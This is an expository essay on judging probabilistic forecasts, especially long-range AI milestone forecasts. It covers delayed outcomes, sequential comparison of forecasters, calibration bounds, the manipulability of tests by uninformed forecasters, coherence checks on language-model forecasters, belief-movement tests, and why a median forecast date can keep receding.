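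They found that delay is much less harmful if the outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Delay then adds a limited amount to the regret instead of multiplying it, because each outcome that arrives is informative about every later round. In the 30-year example, though, the first 31 of the 60 forecasts would still have to be made before any outcome was known. It also seems unwise to assume that AI progress over the next 30 years will be a series of draws from one fixed distribution.

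If delays grow without limit, average regret may be a bad measure even in theory. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show this with fair coins, grouped like the digits of π in the earlier example. Forecasters predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times and so on, and see each coin only after they have finished predicting it. The best forecast is always 50%. But whenever a coin lands heads, the best forecaster's average Brier score is then at least 0.15 worse than that of a gambler who always says 100% heads, and the order reverses when the next coin lands tails.

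Long-range questions about AI could behave similarly, since many may depend on one fact, such as whether progress slows in the 2030s. A forecaster who happened to guess that fact correctly would then look brilliant. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor address this by comparing forecasters only on widely spaced, independent questions. Their algorithm eventually matches any forecaster in the group who gives the true probabilities, but they describe their bounds on how long this takes as "very, very weak".

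### Comparing two forecasters as results come in

An evaluator may want to know which of two forecasters has done better so far, and to check again whenever more questions resolve. The standard method is the Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, which checks whether the average difference between the two forecasters' scores is too large to be due to chance. The test uses an approximation that is accurate for large samples, and it assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the period.

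The test is designed to be run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An evaluator who repeats it after every question has many chances of getting a false positive. Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, simulated an optimist and a pessimist who were equally far from the true probabilities, and ran the test after each of 10,000 outcomes. The probability that the test had wrongly declared the optimist better at least once should have stayed below 5%, but it passed 5% after roughly 100 outcomes and kept rising.

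Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that *every* interval contains the true average difference at its time. This guarantee holds however often an evaluator checks the results and whenever they decide to stop.

The method relies on a fact that Jean Ville proved in 1939. A gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt, and never gets a bet with a positive expected profit has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40. For each possible value of the average difference, Choe and Ramdas in effect imagine two gamblers. One bets that the difference is larger than this value, the other that it is smaller, and neither can expect a profit if the value is right. The interval contains the values for which neither gambler has reached $40. The true value is excluded only if one of its two gamblers reaches $40, and the chance of that ever happening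 is at most 5%.

Being able to check the results at any time widens the interval only a little. For 60 questions and the Brier score, the simplest version of the method, tuned for that sample size, gives an interval of about ±0.39 around the observed difference. Hoeffding's inequality, which allows only one look, gives ±0.35. Both intervals are too wide to be much use, because two competent forecasters' average Brier scores rarely differ by more than a few hundredths.

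Choe and Ramdas's main version gives narrower intervals when the observed score differences vary little, which helps a lot if the forecasters mostly agree. If one says 80% and the other 90%, the outcome can change the difference between their Brier scores by only 0.2, compared with 2 if one says 0% and the other 100%.

They applied this version to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities derived from betting odds. After the last game, the interval for the betting odds' advantage in average Brier score was 0.0006 to 0.0027. The odds were reliably ahead from about the 10,000th game. The result required no assumption about how baseball works, but detecting such a small difference took roughly four seasons of games.

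The method requires scores with a fixed range, so it doesn't directly cover the log penalty. Choe and Ramdas suggest either capping the penalty, which makes the rule improper, or rescaling the score differences, which gives only a one-sided bound. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the approach to more than two forecasters.

A confidence sequence measures which forecaster has done better so far on resolved questions. Choe and Ramdas stress that concluding the same forecaster will do better in future requires a further assumption, because the forecasters or the world could change.

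Late outcomes are a problem here too. Choe and Ramdas offered some conservative tests for forecasts that resolve several rounds later, but described a tight confidence sequence as an open problem. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) uses a workaround similar to the rotating copies. It splits the forecasts into streams in which each outcome arrives before the next forecast, runs a confidence sequence on each stream, and divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the streams.

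Yearly forecasts made 30 years ahead would form 31 streams, each with at most two forecasts after 60 years. Even Hoeffding's single-look inequality would then give an interval of about ±2.7 for each stream. Average Brier scores can't differ by more than 1, so the evaluator would learn nothing from these intervals.

Pooling the evidence from the streams is also difficult, because an evaluator could decide to stop based on news about questions that are still open. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) notes that a plain average of the streams' evidence doesn't remain valid in that case, and proposes a correction.

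### How fast can calibration be guaranteed?

A forecaster can also aim for calibration against every possible sequence of outcomes. To measure how far T forecasts are from this, take each probability p that the forecaster used, and compare the number of those events that happened with the number expected:

calibration error = sum over p of |events that happened − p × forecasts of p|

If a forecaster says 30% on 40 occasions and 24 of the events happen, those forecasts add |24 − 12| = 12 to the total. Dividing the total by T gives the average gap.

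Even a forecaster who knows the exact probabilities should expect some calibration error, because outcomes are random. For 1,000 independent events whose probabilities take only ten different values, the expected error can be as high as about 40, which is an average gap of 4 percentage points between the forecasts and the observed frequencies.

In the worst case, an adversary picks each outcome after studying all the earlier forecasts, so the forecaster needs to randomize. If the adversary could predict each forecast, it could choose "no" whenever the forecast was 50% or more and "yes" otherwise, and the average gap would never fall below 50 points. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a randomizing forecaster can keep the expected total calibration error over T forecasts to the order of T^(2/3). The average gap then shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as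 many forecasts.

*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) outlines one way to get this rate. The forecaster uses only m evenly spaced probabilities. Rounding to them adds an error of up to about T/m, and the randomness of the outcomes adds about √(mT). A larger m reduces the rounding error but leaves fewer forecasts at each probability to average out the randomness. The two errors are about equal when m is about T^(1/3). With T = 1,000 forecasts and m = 10 probabilities, both are about 100.

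Nobody improved on the exponent 2/3 for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues did so in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024), though they didn't work out by how much. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, an exponent of about 0.6629, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (October 2026). Dagan and colleagues also proved that no forecaster can guarantee an exponent below 0.5438, so the best possible exponent is between these two figures.

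The improvement matters more to mathematicians than to forecasters. If the old and new bounds had the same constant, the new bound would be about 5% lower after a million forecasts. These results also describe how fast the error grows only up to a constant factor, and we would need that constant to turn them into a guarantee for 60 forecasts.

Even with a constant of one, the T^(2/3) bound would be too weak to be useful for long-range forecasts. For yearly forecasts made 30 years ahead, rotating 31 copies of the method would multiply the bound by the cube root of 31, or about 3.1. With 60 forecasts, the bound on the calibration error would be 48, which allows an average gap of 80 percentage points. Always forecasting 50% keeps the gap to at most 50 points and requires no randomization, past outcomes or knowledge of the subject.

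## Can a test tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one?

Someone who knows nothing about the weather can become calibrated on any sequence of wet and dry days by randomizing their forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), so good calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

Suppose it rains every second day. Someone who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, and so is someone who correctly alternates between 0% and 100%. A third forecaster says 10% before every dry day and 90% before every wet one. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but has a better Brier score (0.01) than the one who always says 50% (0.25). *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) uses these forecasts to show how weak a requirement calibration is.

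Always saying 50% works only if it rains on half the days. A method that works for any weather is a little more complicated. This is a simplified version of the one in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*:

1. Use only a few evenly spaced probabilities, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each one, keep track of how many more or fewer wet days there have been than forecast.
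2. If there is a probability with no error so far, forecast that.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring probabilities where the lower one has had too many wet days and the higher one too few. Choose between them at random.

Step 3 always works because forecasts of 0% can only be too low and forecasts of 100% can only be too high, so the error has to change direction somewhere in between.

Suppose the forecaster has said 40% on ten days, six of them wet, and 50% on ten other days, three of them wet. The first group has two wet days too many and the second has two too few, so the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%. If it then rains, a forecast of 40% adds 0.6 to the first error, and a forecast of 50% takes 0.5 off the second. If it stays dry, 40% takes off 0.4 and 50% adds 0.5. Either way, the total error grows by 0.05 on average, which is half the spacing between the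 probabilities. With probabilities one point apart, it would grow by only 0.005. (If the two errors had different sizes, the forecaster would need to weight the coin.)

An evaluator could apply a stricter test by also checking calibration on selected days. If the weather always alternates between two wet days and two dry ones, a forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, and also on odd days and even days separately. The same forecaster would fail a check on the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a single randomized method can eventually pass every such check that a computer program could carry out, and the method doesn't have to predict well to do so. Calibration concerns how past forecasts compare with past outcomes. Foster and Vohra contrast it with the merging of opinions that Blackwell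 and Dubins studied, which concerns forecasts of the future.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, shows that a very broad class of tests, not just calibration, can't catch the uninformed forecaster.

A test here is any rule that takes a fixed number of forecasts and their outcomes and returns a pass or a fail. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities must pass with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, some randomized strategy that requires no knowledge of the events also passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence of outcomes.

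For example, suppose a forecaster assigns a probability to a milestone arriving in each of the next 20 years, and to it arriving later, for 21 possible outcomes. The evaluator fails the forecast if the outcome the forecaster rated least likely happens. The least likely of 21 outcomes has a probability of at most 1/21, so a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass at least 95.2% of the time.

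Any single forecast will fail on one of the 21 outcomes. But an uninformed forecaster can pick an outcome at random, give it 4%, and give each of the others 4.8%. They fail only if the outcome they picked happens. The chance of that is 1 in 21 whichever outcome occurs, so they pass 95.2% of the time too.

To prove the theorem for every test, imagine a game in which an opponent chooses the outcomes and the forecaster wins by passing the test:

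1. Suppose the opponent had to reveal their plan first, including the probabilities of any random choices. The forecaster could announce those probabilities, which would be the true ones, and pass with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomize. Under suitable conditions, which hold here, the forecaster can do just as well without seeing the opponent's plan.
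3. So there is one randomized strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε against every plan, including a plan to produce one particular sequence for certain.

The theorem assumes a single forecaster who knows the test and can randomize, and a test that doesn't rule out any theory in advance. It also assumes that the outcomes don't depend on the forecaster's random choices before the forecast is made.

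Keeping the test secret helps only to a limited extent. If the evaluator draws a test at random from a known list, the forecaster can treat the whole random draw as one test. But *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) points out that no strategy can pass all such tests at once, so a forecaster with no idea what the test will be can't be sure of passing.

Olszewski and Sandroni also explain why this matters to anyone hiring an expert. Suppose the evaluator pays $100 for a forecast and charges a $1,000 penalty if it fails a test with a 5% error rate. An informed expert expects to make at least $50. If anyone can pass the test 95% of the time, an uninformed forecaster also expects to make at least $50, so the evaluator can't tell whether someone who accepts the contract is informed.

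Proper scoring rules don't solve this problem. The best possible average log penalty is 0.69 for tosses of a fair coin and zero for rain that falls exactly every other day. A forecaster who averages 0.69 may know everything about the events or nothing, and an evaluator can't tell which without knowing how predictable the events were. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scoring rules are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate a single forecaster.

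### Ruling out some theories in advance

An evaluator can avoid Sandroni's theorem by restricting what the forecaster can say. Suppose the evaluator assumes that every day has the same independent chance of rain, and asks the forecaster to name it. After 740 days, the evaluator fails anyone whose number is more than 5 percentage points from the observed frequency. By Hoeffding's inequality, a forecaster who names the true chance passes at least 95% of the time, while one who picks a number at random passes only about 10% of the time.

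The minimax argument fails because the opponent can now choose by coin toss between a climate with a 30% chance of rain and one with a 70% chance. The forecaster's best reply would be to announce this mixture, but the rules allow only a single fixed chance.

*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test that allows a much wider class of theories. The forecaster must name a date by which they will have learned enough from the data to make a sharp prediction about later frequencies. An informed forecaster passes the test, but an uninformed one has no strategy that is guaranteed to pass.

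However, the evaluator will reject a true theory that falls outside the permitted class. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) shows that some restriction is unavoidable if the test has to catch strategic forecasters within a given number of periods. It's hard to think of a restriction we could be confident in for AI milestones. A milestone that can arrive only once has no long-run frequency to predict.

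### Asking for the whole theory

Another approach is to require the forecaster to state a complete theory at the start, with a forecast for every possible history. In the preliminary paper *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) prove that an infinitely long test of such theories can be designed so that the true theory passes and an uninformed forecaster can't manipulate the test. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

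Olszewski and Sandroni do not need that assumption, and in one version of their test, any failure occurs after finitely many days. The test uses a list of infinite sequences, chosen so that every finite run of outcomes is the beginning of one of them. Suppose the first sequence is an endless dry spell. The evaluator finds the smallest number of days for which the theory gives a probability of at most 1/64 to a dry start of that length followed by rain at some later time. If the theory is that each day is a fair coin toss, that number is six, so the theory fails if the first six days are dry and it rains later. The second sequence gets a limit of 1/128, the third 1/256 and so on, so a true theory has at most a 1/32 chance of failing.

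An uninformed forecaster could choose a theory at random. But for any method of choosing, there is a dry spell long enough that, if rain follows it, the forecaster will almost certainly fail the test.

That could take an extremely long time, since the forecaster might choose among theories that predict a million dry days. Olszewski and Sandroni claim only that an uninformed forecaster would fail their test on some sequences, not that failure is likely. They also don't claim that a theory that passes must be close to the truth.

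The evaluator needs the complete theory to calculate whether it implied the dry spell would probably end. *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that a test can keep out uninformed forecasters only if it uses forecasts about data that haven't arrived yet. Shmaya proved that uninformed forecasters can manipulate even infinite tests that use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made, except for tests too exotic for standard probability theory to handle. An AI forecaster that publishes a model could in principle supply all the forecasts that a test of the complete theory requires, but someone who forecasts by judgement could not.

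### Making the bluff hard to compute

Sandroni's proof shows that a strategy exists, but the forecaster might not be able to calculate it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) construct a test that is quick to run but very hard for an uninformed forecaster to pass.

In one version, the outcomes spell out a large number in binary, followed by its factors. The test fails anyone who didn't give the correct factors a high probability, and it can easily check the factors by multiplying them. Someone who knows how the sequence was produced can predict the factors, but an uninformed forecaster who wanted to be sure of passing would need a fast way to factor large numbers. Foster and Vohra think such a method is unlikely to exist.

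This doesn't help with ordinary calibration tests, because *Expressible inspections* (2013) notes that researchers have found a fast strategy for passing each of them. It's also unclear how to build a hard computational problem into a question about when AI will reach some milestone, since the evaluator doesn't control how the outcomes are produced.

### Comparing two forecasters

The most practical solution is to compare forecasters with one another. Given two forecasters, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, multiply the probabilities each one gave to what happened and pick the one with the larger product, who is also the one with the better total log score. The ratio of the two products is called the likelihood ratio.

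Suppose one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities. The uninformed forecaster's product divided by the informed one's then behaves like the money of Ville's gambler, who can't expect to make a profit. So whatever strategy the uninformed forecaster uses, even a randomized one, the chance that their product is ever at least 20 times the informed forecaster's is at most 1 in 20.

How quickly the informed forecaster pulls ahead depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. If the true probability is always 80% and the uninformed one always says 50%, the informed forecaster needs about 16 independent questions for an expected lead equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 20. If the uninformed one says 70%, it takes about 116. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove more generally that an uninformed forecaster will probably lose unless its probabilities are close to the true ones in all but a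 fixed number of periods.

The minimax argument fails here because an informed rival may have information that the uninformed forecaster's best reply doesn't take into account. Suppose an opponent secretly tosses a coin each day to decide whether the chance of rain will be 10% or 90%. Someone who can't see the coin should say 50%, and no test of that person alone could fault them, since the overall chance is 50%. But a rival who sees the coin will say 10% or 90%, and after about eight days their expected lead will be equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 20.

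*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends calibration instead. Its test groups days by what both forecasters said. If one said 40% and the other 30% on the same days, the frequency of the event on those days can't match both numbers. An informed forecaster always passes in the long run. An uninformed forecaster tested alongside an informed one will fail for almost all true processes, in the topological sense that Belot used. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no general upper limit on how long that takes.

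A test that compares forecasters can rank them without showing that the top one is right. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) gives the example of a fair coin and two forecasters, one who always gives heads a 60% chance and one who always gives it 10%. After ten tosses with five heads, the likelihood ratio favours the first by about 135 to 1, although both are wrong. Kavaler and Smorodinsky still show that a test based on this ratio is essentially the only one with three properties they consider natural. Roughly, the result doesn't depend on who the forecasters are, neither forecaster should expect the test to strongly favour the other, and a forecaster who gave an event a relatively high probability has some chance of coming out ahead if it happens.

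If all the forecasters are uninformed, the impossibility result holds again. Olszewski and Sandroni prove in *Manipulability of comparative tests* that each forecaster can, even without coordinating with the others, produce false forecasts that are likely to pass any test that passes true ones. Feinberg and Stewart propose a stricter test. Two uninformed forecasters who don't coordinate can both pass it on only a topologically small set of outcome sequences, but it also fails some informed forecasters.

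An evaluator who has no second forecaster for comparison can use their own forecasts instead. In Stewart (2009), *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, the evaluator starts with probabilities for the processes that might produce the events and updates them as outcomes arrive. A likelihood test can then usually separate informed forecasters from uninformed ones. It rejects informed forecasters when the evaluator would quickly have learned the true probabilities anyway, which seems acceptable because the evaluator had little need of an expert in those cases.

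### Do real forecasters cheat like this?

Probably very few people choose their forecasts by solving a game against an imaginary opponent. A forecaster who wants to look calibrated can usually state the base rate, which requires no game theory. The theorems are more useful for judging how much evidence a pass provides. If informed and uninformed forecasters both pass a test 95% of the time, a pass shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether a forecaster is informed. But if a forecaster gets ahead of a rival by a factor of 20, either the rival's probabilities were wrong or something happened that had at most a 5% chance.

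People manipulate performance measures when money is at stake. Foster and Vohra point out that fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a very large loss. A forecaster could do the equivalent by giving rare events far too little probability and hoping that none happen before the evaluation.

A forecaster can also get a good score by copying the crowd's forecast. ForecastBench, a public benchmark of AI forecasting, takes half its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, and gives many of its entrants the crowd's latest probability or price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that submitting this number unchanged would score 70.93 on the benchmark's index, where always saying 50% scores 50. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard in August 2026, 204 scored 70.93 or lower.

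ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't. The models would have scored higher than 68.1 on the same questions by copying the price, so that score doesn't show considerable skill.

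## What do a forecaster's own probabilities show before any outcome?

If a forecaster's probabilities contradict one another, at least one of them must be wrong. An evaluator can discover this today, without any outcomes and without a rival forecaster. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which include these rules for any two events A and B:

| Check | Rule | Example of a violation |
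|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(A) + P(not A) = 100% | 60% for A, 50% for not A |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) can't exceed P(A) or P(B) | 30% for A, 40% for A and B |
| Conditional | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) | 50% for A, 40% for B given A, 30% for both |
| Deadline | The probability can't fall as the deadline gets later | 50% before 2028, 40% before 2030 |

A forecaster who draws a single curve for the date of a milestone passes the deadline check automatically. Comparing the probabilities of different milestones is more revealing. An AI that outperforms the best experts at virtually every cognitive task could also do the work of the best programmers, so a forecaster shouldn't give the first milestone a higher probability than the second by any given date. This comparison works only if the definitions match, and they often don't.

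### From a contradiction to a sure loss

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, and is willing to trade at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster a 50-cent share that pays $1 if the milestone arrives before 2028, and buys from the forecaster a 40-cent share that pays $1 if it arrives before 2030. The forecaster is now down 10 cents.

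The forecaster loses money whatever happens. If the milestone arrives before 2028, each side owes the other $1, so the forecaster is still down 10 cents. If it arrives in 2028 or 2029, only the forecaster pays, and the loss grows to $1.10. If it arrives later or never, neither side owes anything and the loss is 10 cents.

Incoherence also guarantees a worse score than necessary. Replacing the two probabilities with 45% and 45% improves the total Brier score in every case:

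| Milestone arrives | Score for 50% and 40% | Score for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| In 2028 or 2029 | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Later or never | 0.410 | 0.405 |

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better total score whatever happens. But no coherent set beats another coherent set in every case, so coherence can't settle a disagreement between two coherent forecasters. For example, giving the milestone a 1% chance before 2028 and 2% before 2030 is coherent, and so is giving it 90% and 95%.

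### Checking language models

Language models will answer thousands of overlapping questions, which human forecasters rarely have the patience to do. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) compiled 380 forecasting questions, most of them from an existing dataset, and tested two OpenAI models on 1,220 variants of them. In one pair of questions, they asked whether more than half of US senators would be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer would be.

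They scored violations from 0 to 1 and called anything above 0.2 strong. For a question and its negation, this means that the two probabilities missed 100% by more than 20 points. These are the shares of strong violations:

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as sports records | 42.0% | 16.0% |
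| Conditional probabilities | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The better model was more coherent overall, but only slightly more coherent on conditional probabilities. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its negation, strong violations of the negation check fell to 2.9%. However, strong violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, so training a model to pass one check may not make it more coherent in general.

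Whether coherent models are also more accurate is a separate question. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, investigated it with ten checks and several thousand sets of related questions:

1. They collected questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and used a language model to write more from news articles.
2. The model combined these into logically related sets, such as P, Q and "both P and Q". It favoured pairs that had something to do with each other, to avoid asking about SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice production.
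3. The model then checked each set and rejected any whose wording didn't fit the intended relation.
4. Each forecaster, a language model with a particular prompt, answered every question separately.

Paleka and colleagues measured violations by treating the answers as prices in an imaginary market. A trader who moves a probability from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

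If a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the trader can move them to about 45% and 55% and earn roughly one cent whether or not the event happens. If the model gives 89% and 1%, the total is also 10 points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is almost six cents. Like the log penalty, the guaranteed profit is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. A profit of one cent or more counts as a failure, and o1-mini, then one of OpenAI's best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the sets.

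All the original questions had resolved by the end of August 2024, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
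| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check's impressive result comes from a comparison that covers few forecasters and excludes those with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others. The models' error rates on a university-level knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below those of the combined checks. (A second way of measuring violations had higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.) Coherence may therefore partly reflect general ability.

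The same method works for questions that nobody can score yet. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets built from 900 questions that resolve by 2028. An evaluator can rank models on these sets now and check in 2028 whether the more coherent models were more accurate. Until then, evaluators can only guess whether the correlations from 2024 hold over longer horizons, because they come from questions that resolved within months.

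### More coherent without being more accurate

Newer models are still incoherent when they answer related questions separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, equipped with a search engine, on questions from ForecastBench and related questions written by another model. The sum of its probabilities for an event and its negation typically differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models did very well on two checks of coherence among the possible outcomes of a single event. Probabilities are presumably easier to keep coherent when a model gives them all in one answer.

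Yuan and colleagues then tried several ways of improving the forecasts:

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent probabilities | −2.8% |
| Have an untrained language model reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% |
| Average ten separate forecasts of the same question | −6.6% |
| Train a model to reconcile the forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |

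The first two methods removed every violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The trained model left some violations but was the most accurate, mostly because its input included the reasons for each forecast.

For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set always has a better total score, but that total includes all the related questions. Yuan and colleagues scored only the original ones, so their finding that coherence helped little doesn't contradict this. In their example, a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest coherent answer is 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change improves the second forecast but worsens the first, which was exactly right.

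A forecaster can also pass many checks without knowing anything. Someone who says 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used, including those for negations and reworded questions. They fail the conditional check, which requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. A forecaster who gives 100% to everything in one detailed story about the future and 0% to everything else passes all ten, as long as the story is logically possible.

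### How much should a probability move?

A forecaster's probability today should also equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after the next piece of news, weighted by how likely they think each is. Suppose an AI company is about to publish a test result, and a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance it will be good and a 60% chance it will be bad. A good result would raise their probability for some milestone to 60%, and a bad one would lower it to 10%. Their probability today should be 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. If it were lower, they would expect the news to raise it on average, and should raise it now.

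*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test of whether a forecaster updates rationally that doesn't require knowing what the forecaster learned. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

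To see why, let p be the probability now and p′ the probability after the next piece of news. Multiplying out the brackets gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right side, the forecaster already knows 2p − 1, and p − p′ has an expected value of zero because a rational forecaster doesn't expect to revise up or down on average. The expected difference between the movement and the fall in uncertainty is therefore zero for each revision, and also for the sum of any number of revisions.

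In the example, the expected movement is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.21 before the test and 0.15 on average after it, so the expected fall is also 0.06. No uncertainty remains once a question resolves, so a forecaster who starts at 30% should expect a total movement of 0.21.

Suppose a forecaster's probability goes from 0.3 to 0.5, back to 0.3, up to 0.5 and back to 0.3. Each of the four changes adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the movement, for a total of 0.16. The uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen.

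A rational forecaster could easily follow this path, even though it looks like overreaction, because the rule concerns an average over all the paths a forecast might have taken. Suppose that whenever the probability is 30%, the next piece of news either rules the event out (a 40% chance) or raises the probability to 50%. Whenever it is 50%, the next piece of news either confirms the event (a 2 in 7 chance) or lowers the probability to 30%. Every revision is correct, and the exact path above has an 18% chance of occurring. On the other paths, the question is settled within four revisions, and the fall in uncertainty exceeds the movement on average across those paths.

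Augenblick and Rabin also calculate how much movement in a single forecast would be suspicious. By their formula, a rational forecast that starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.48, which would take about 62 swings of 20 points. They think the true limit is lower, but a handful of swings still wouldn't show that a forecaster is irrational. A single forecast that moves very little isn't evidence of irrationality either, because a rational forecaster might receive only small pieces of good news until the event happens.

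### What the movement test finds

The test becomes much more sensitive with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Those whose probabilities moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement seems to be a lasting trait of the forecaster. For sports events on a large betting exchange, price movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty once the economists removed very rapid changes.

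Forecasters whose probabilities move too much may be overreacting to news or forgetting what they knew before, while those whose probabilities move too little may be ignoring news or interpreting it to fit what they already think. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. That could matter for AI forecasts, since a new model or benchmark result appears almost every week and most of them are weak evidence about a milestone in the 2030s.

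Random error in the stated probabilities also looks like excess movement. If a forecaster's answers vary randomly by about 5 percentage points, each revision adds about 0.005 to the expected movement. For a forecast that started at 30%, 42 revisions would double the total expected movement. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for such errors when it applies the measure to language models.

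*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a related test to check whether a language model's starting probability predicted how it would change as the model reasoned step by step. The starting probability shouldn't predict the change, but in 51 of 54 set-ups higher starting probabilities went with larger upward changes, as if the models were reinforcing their first opinion. On forecasting questions the effect averaged about 0.04, so a model that started at 80% would move about 2 points further upward per step than one that started at 30%. Set-ups with a larger effect tended to have worse Brier scores.

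None of these tests can detect ignorance. A forecaster who gives every question a 30% probability and never changes it until the question resolves will pass the movement test, as long as 30% of the events happen.

### Why a median date can keep receding

A forecaster can keep postponing the arrival of AGI without making a mistake, though people often take it as a bad sign. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, about 4.5%. Their median is then 15 years away, in 2041. If AGI hasn't arrived a year later and they have learned nothing else, their median is still 15 years away, which is now 2042. It moves a year later for every year that passes without AGI.

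The receding median is consistent with the rule that a rational forecaster can't expect their probability to move in a particular direction. In 2026 the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2041. A year later there is a 4.5% chance that it has arrived, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 95.5% chance that it hasn't, which lowers it to 47.6%. The weighted average is still 50%. We see the median recede because we are looking only at the case in which the milestone hasn't arrived.

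How far a median should recede depends on the shape of the forecast. If the forecaster learns nothing except that the event hasn't happened, the new median should be the date by which the old forecast gave a probability of

50% + half the probability on the dates that have passed

If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over the next 20 years, the first year holds 5%. If that year passes without the event, the new median is the date by which the original forecast gave the event a 52.5% chance of happening, only half a year later than the old median.

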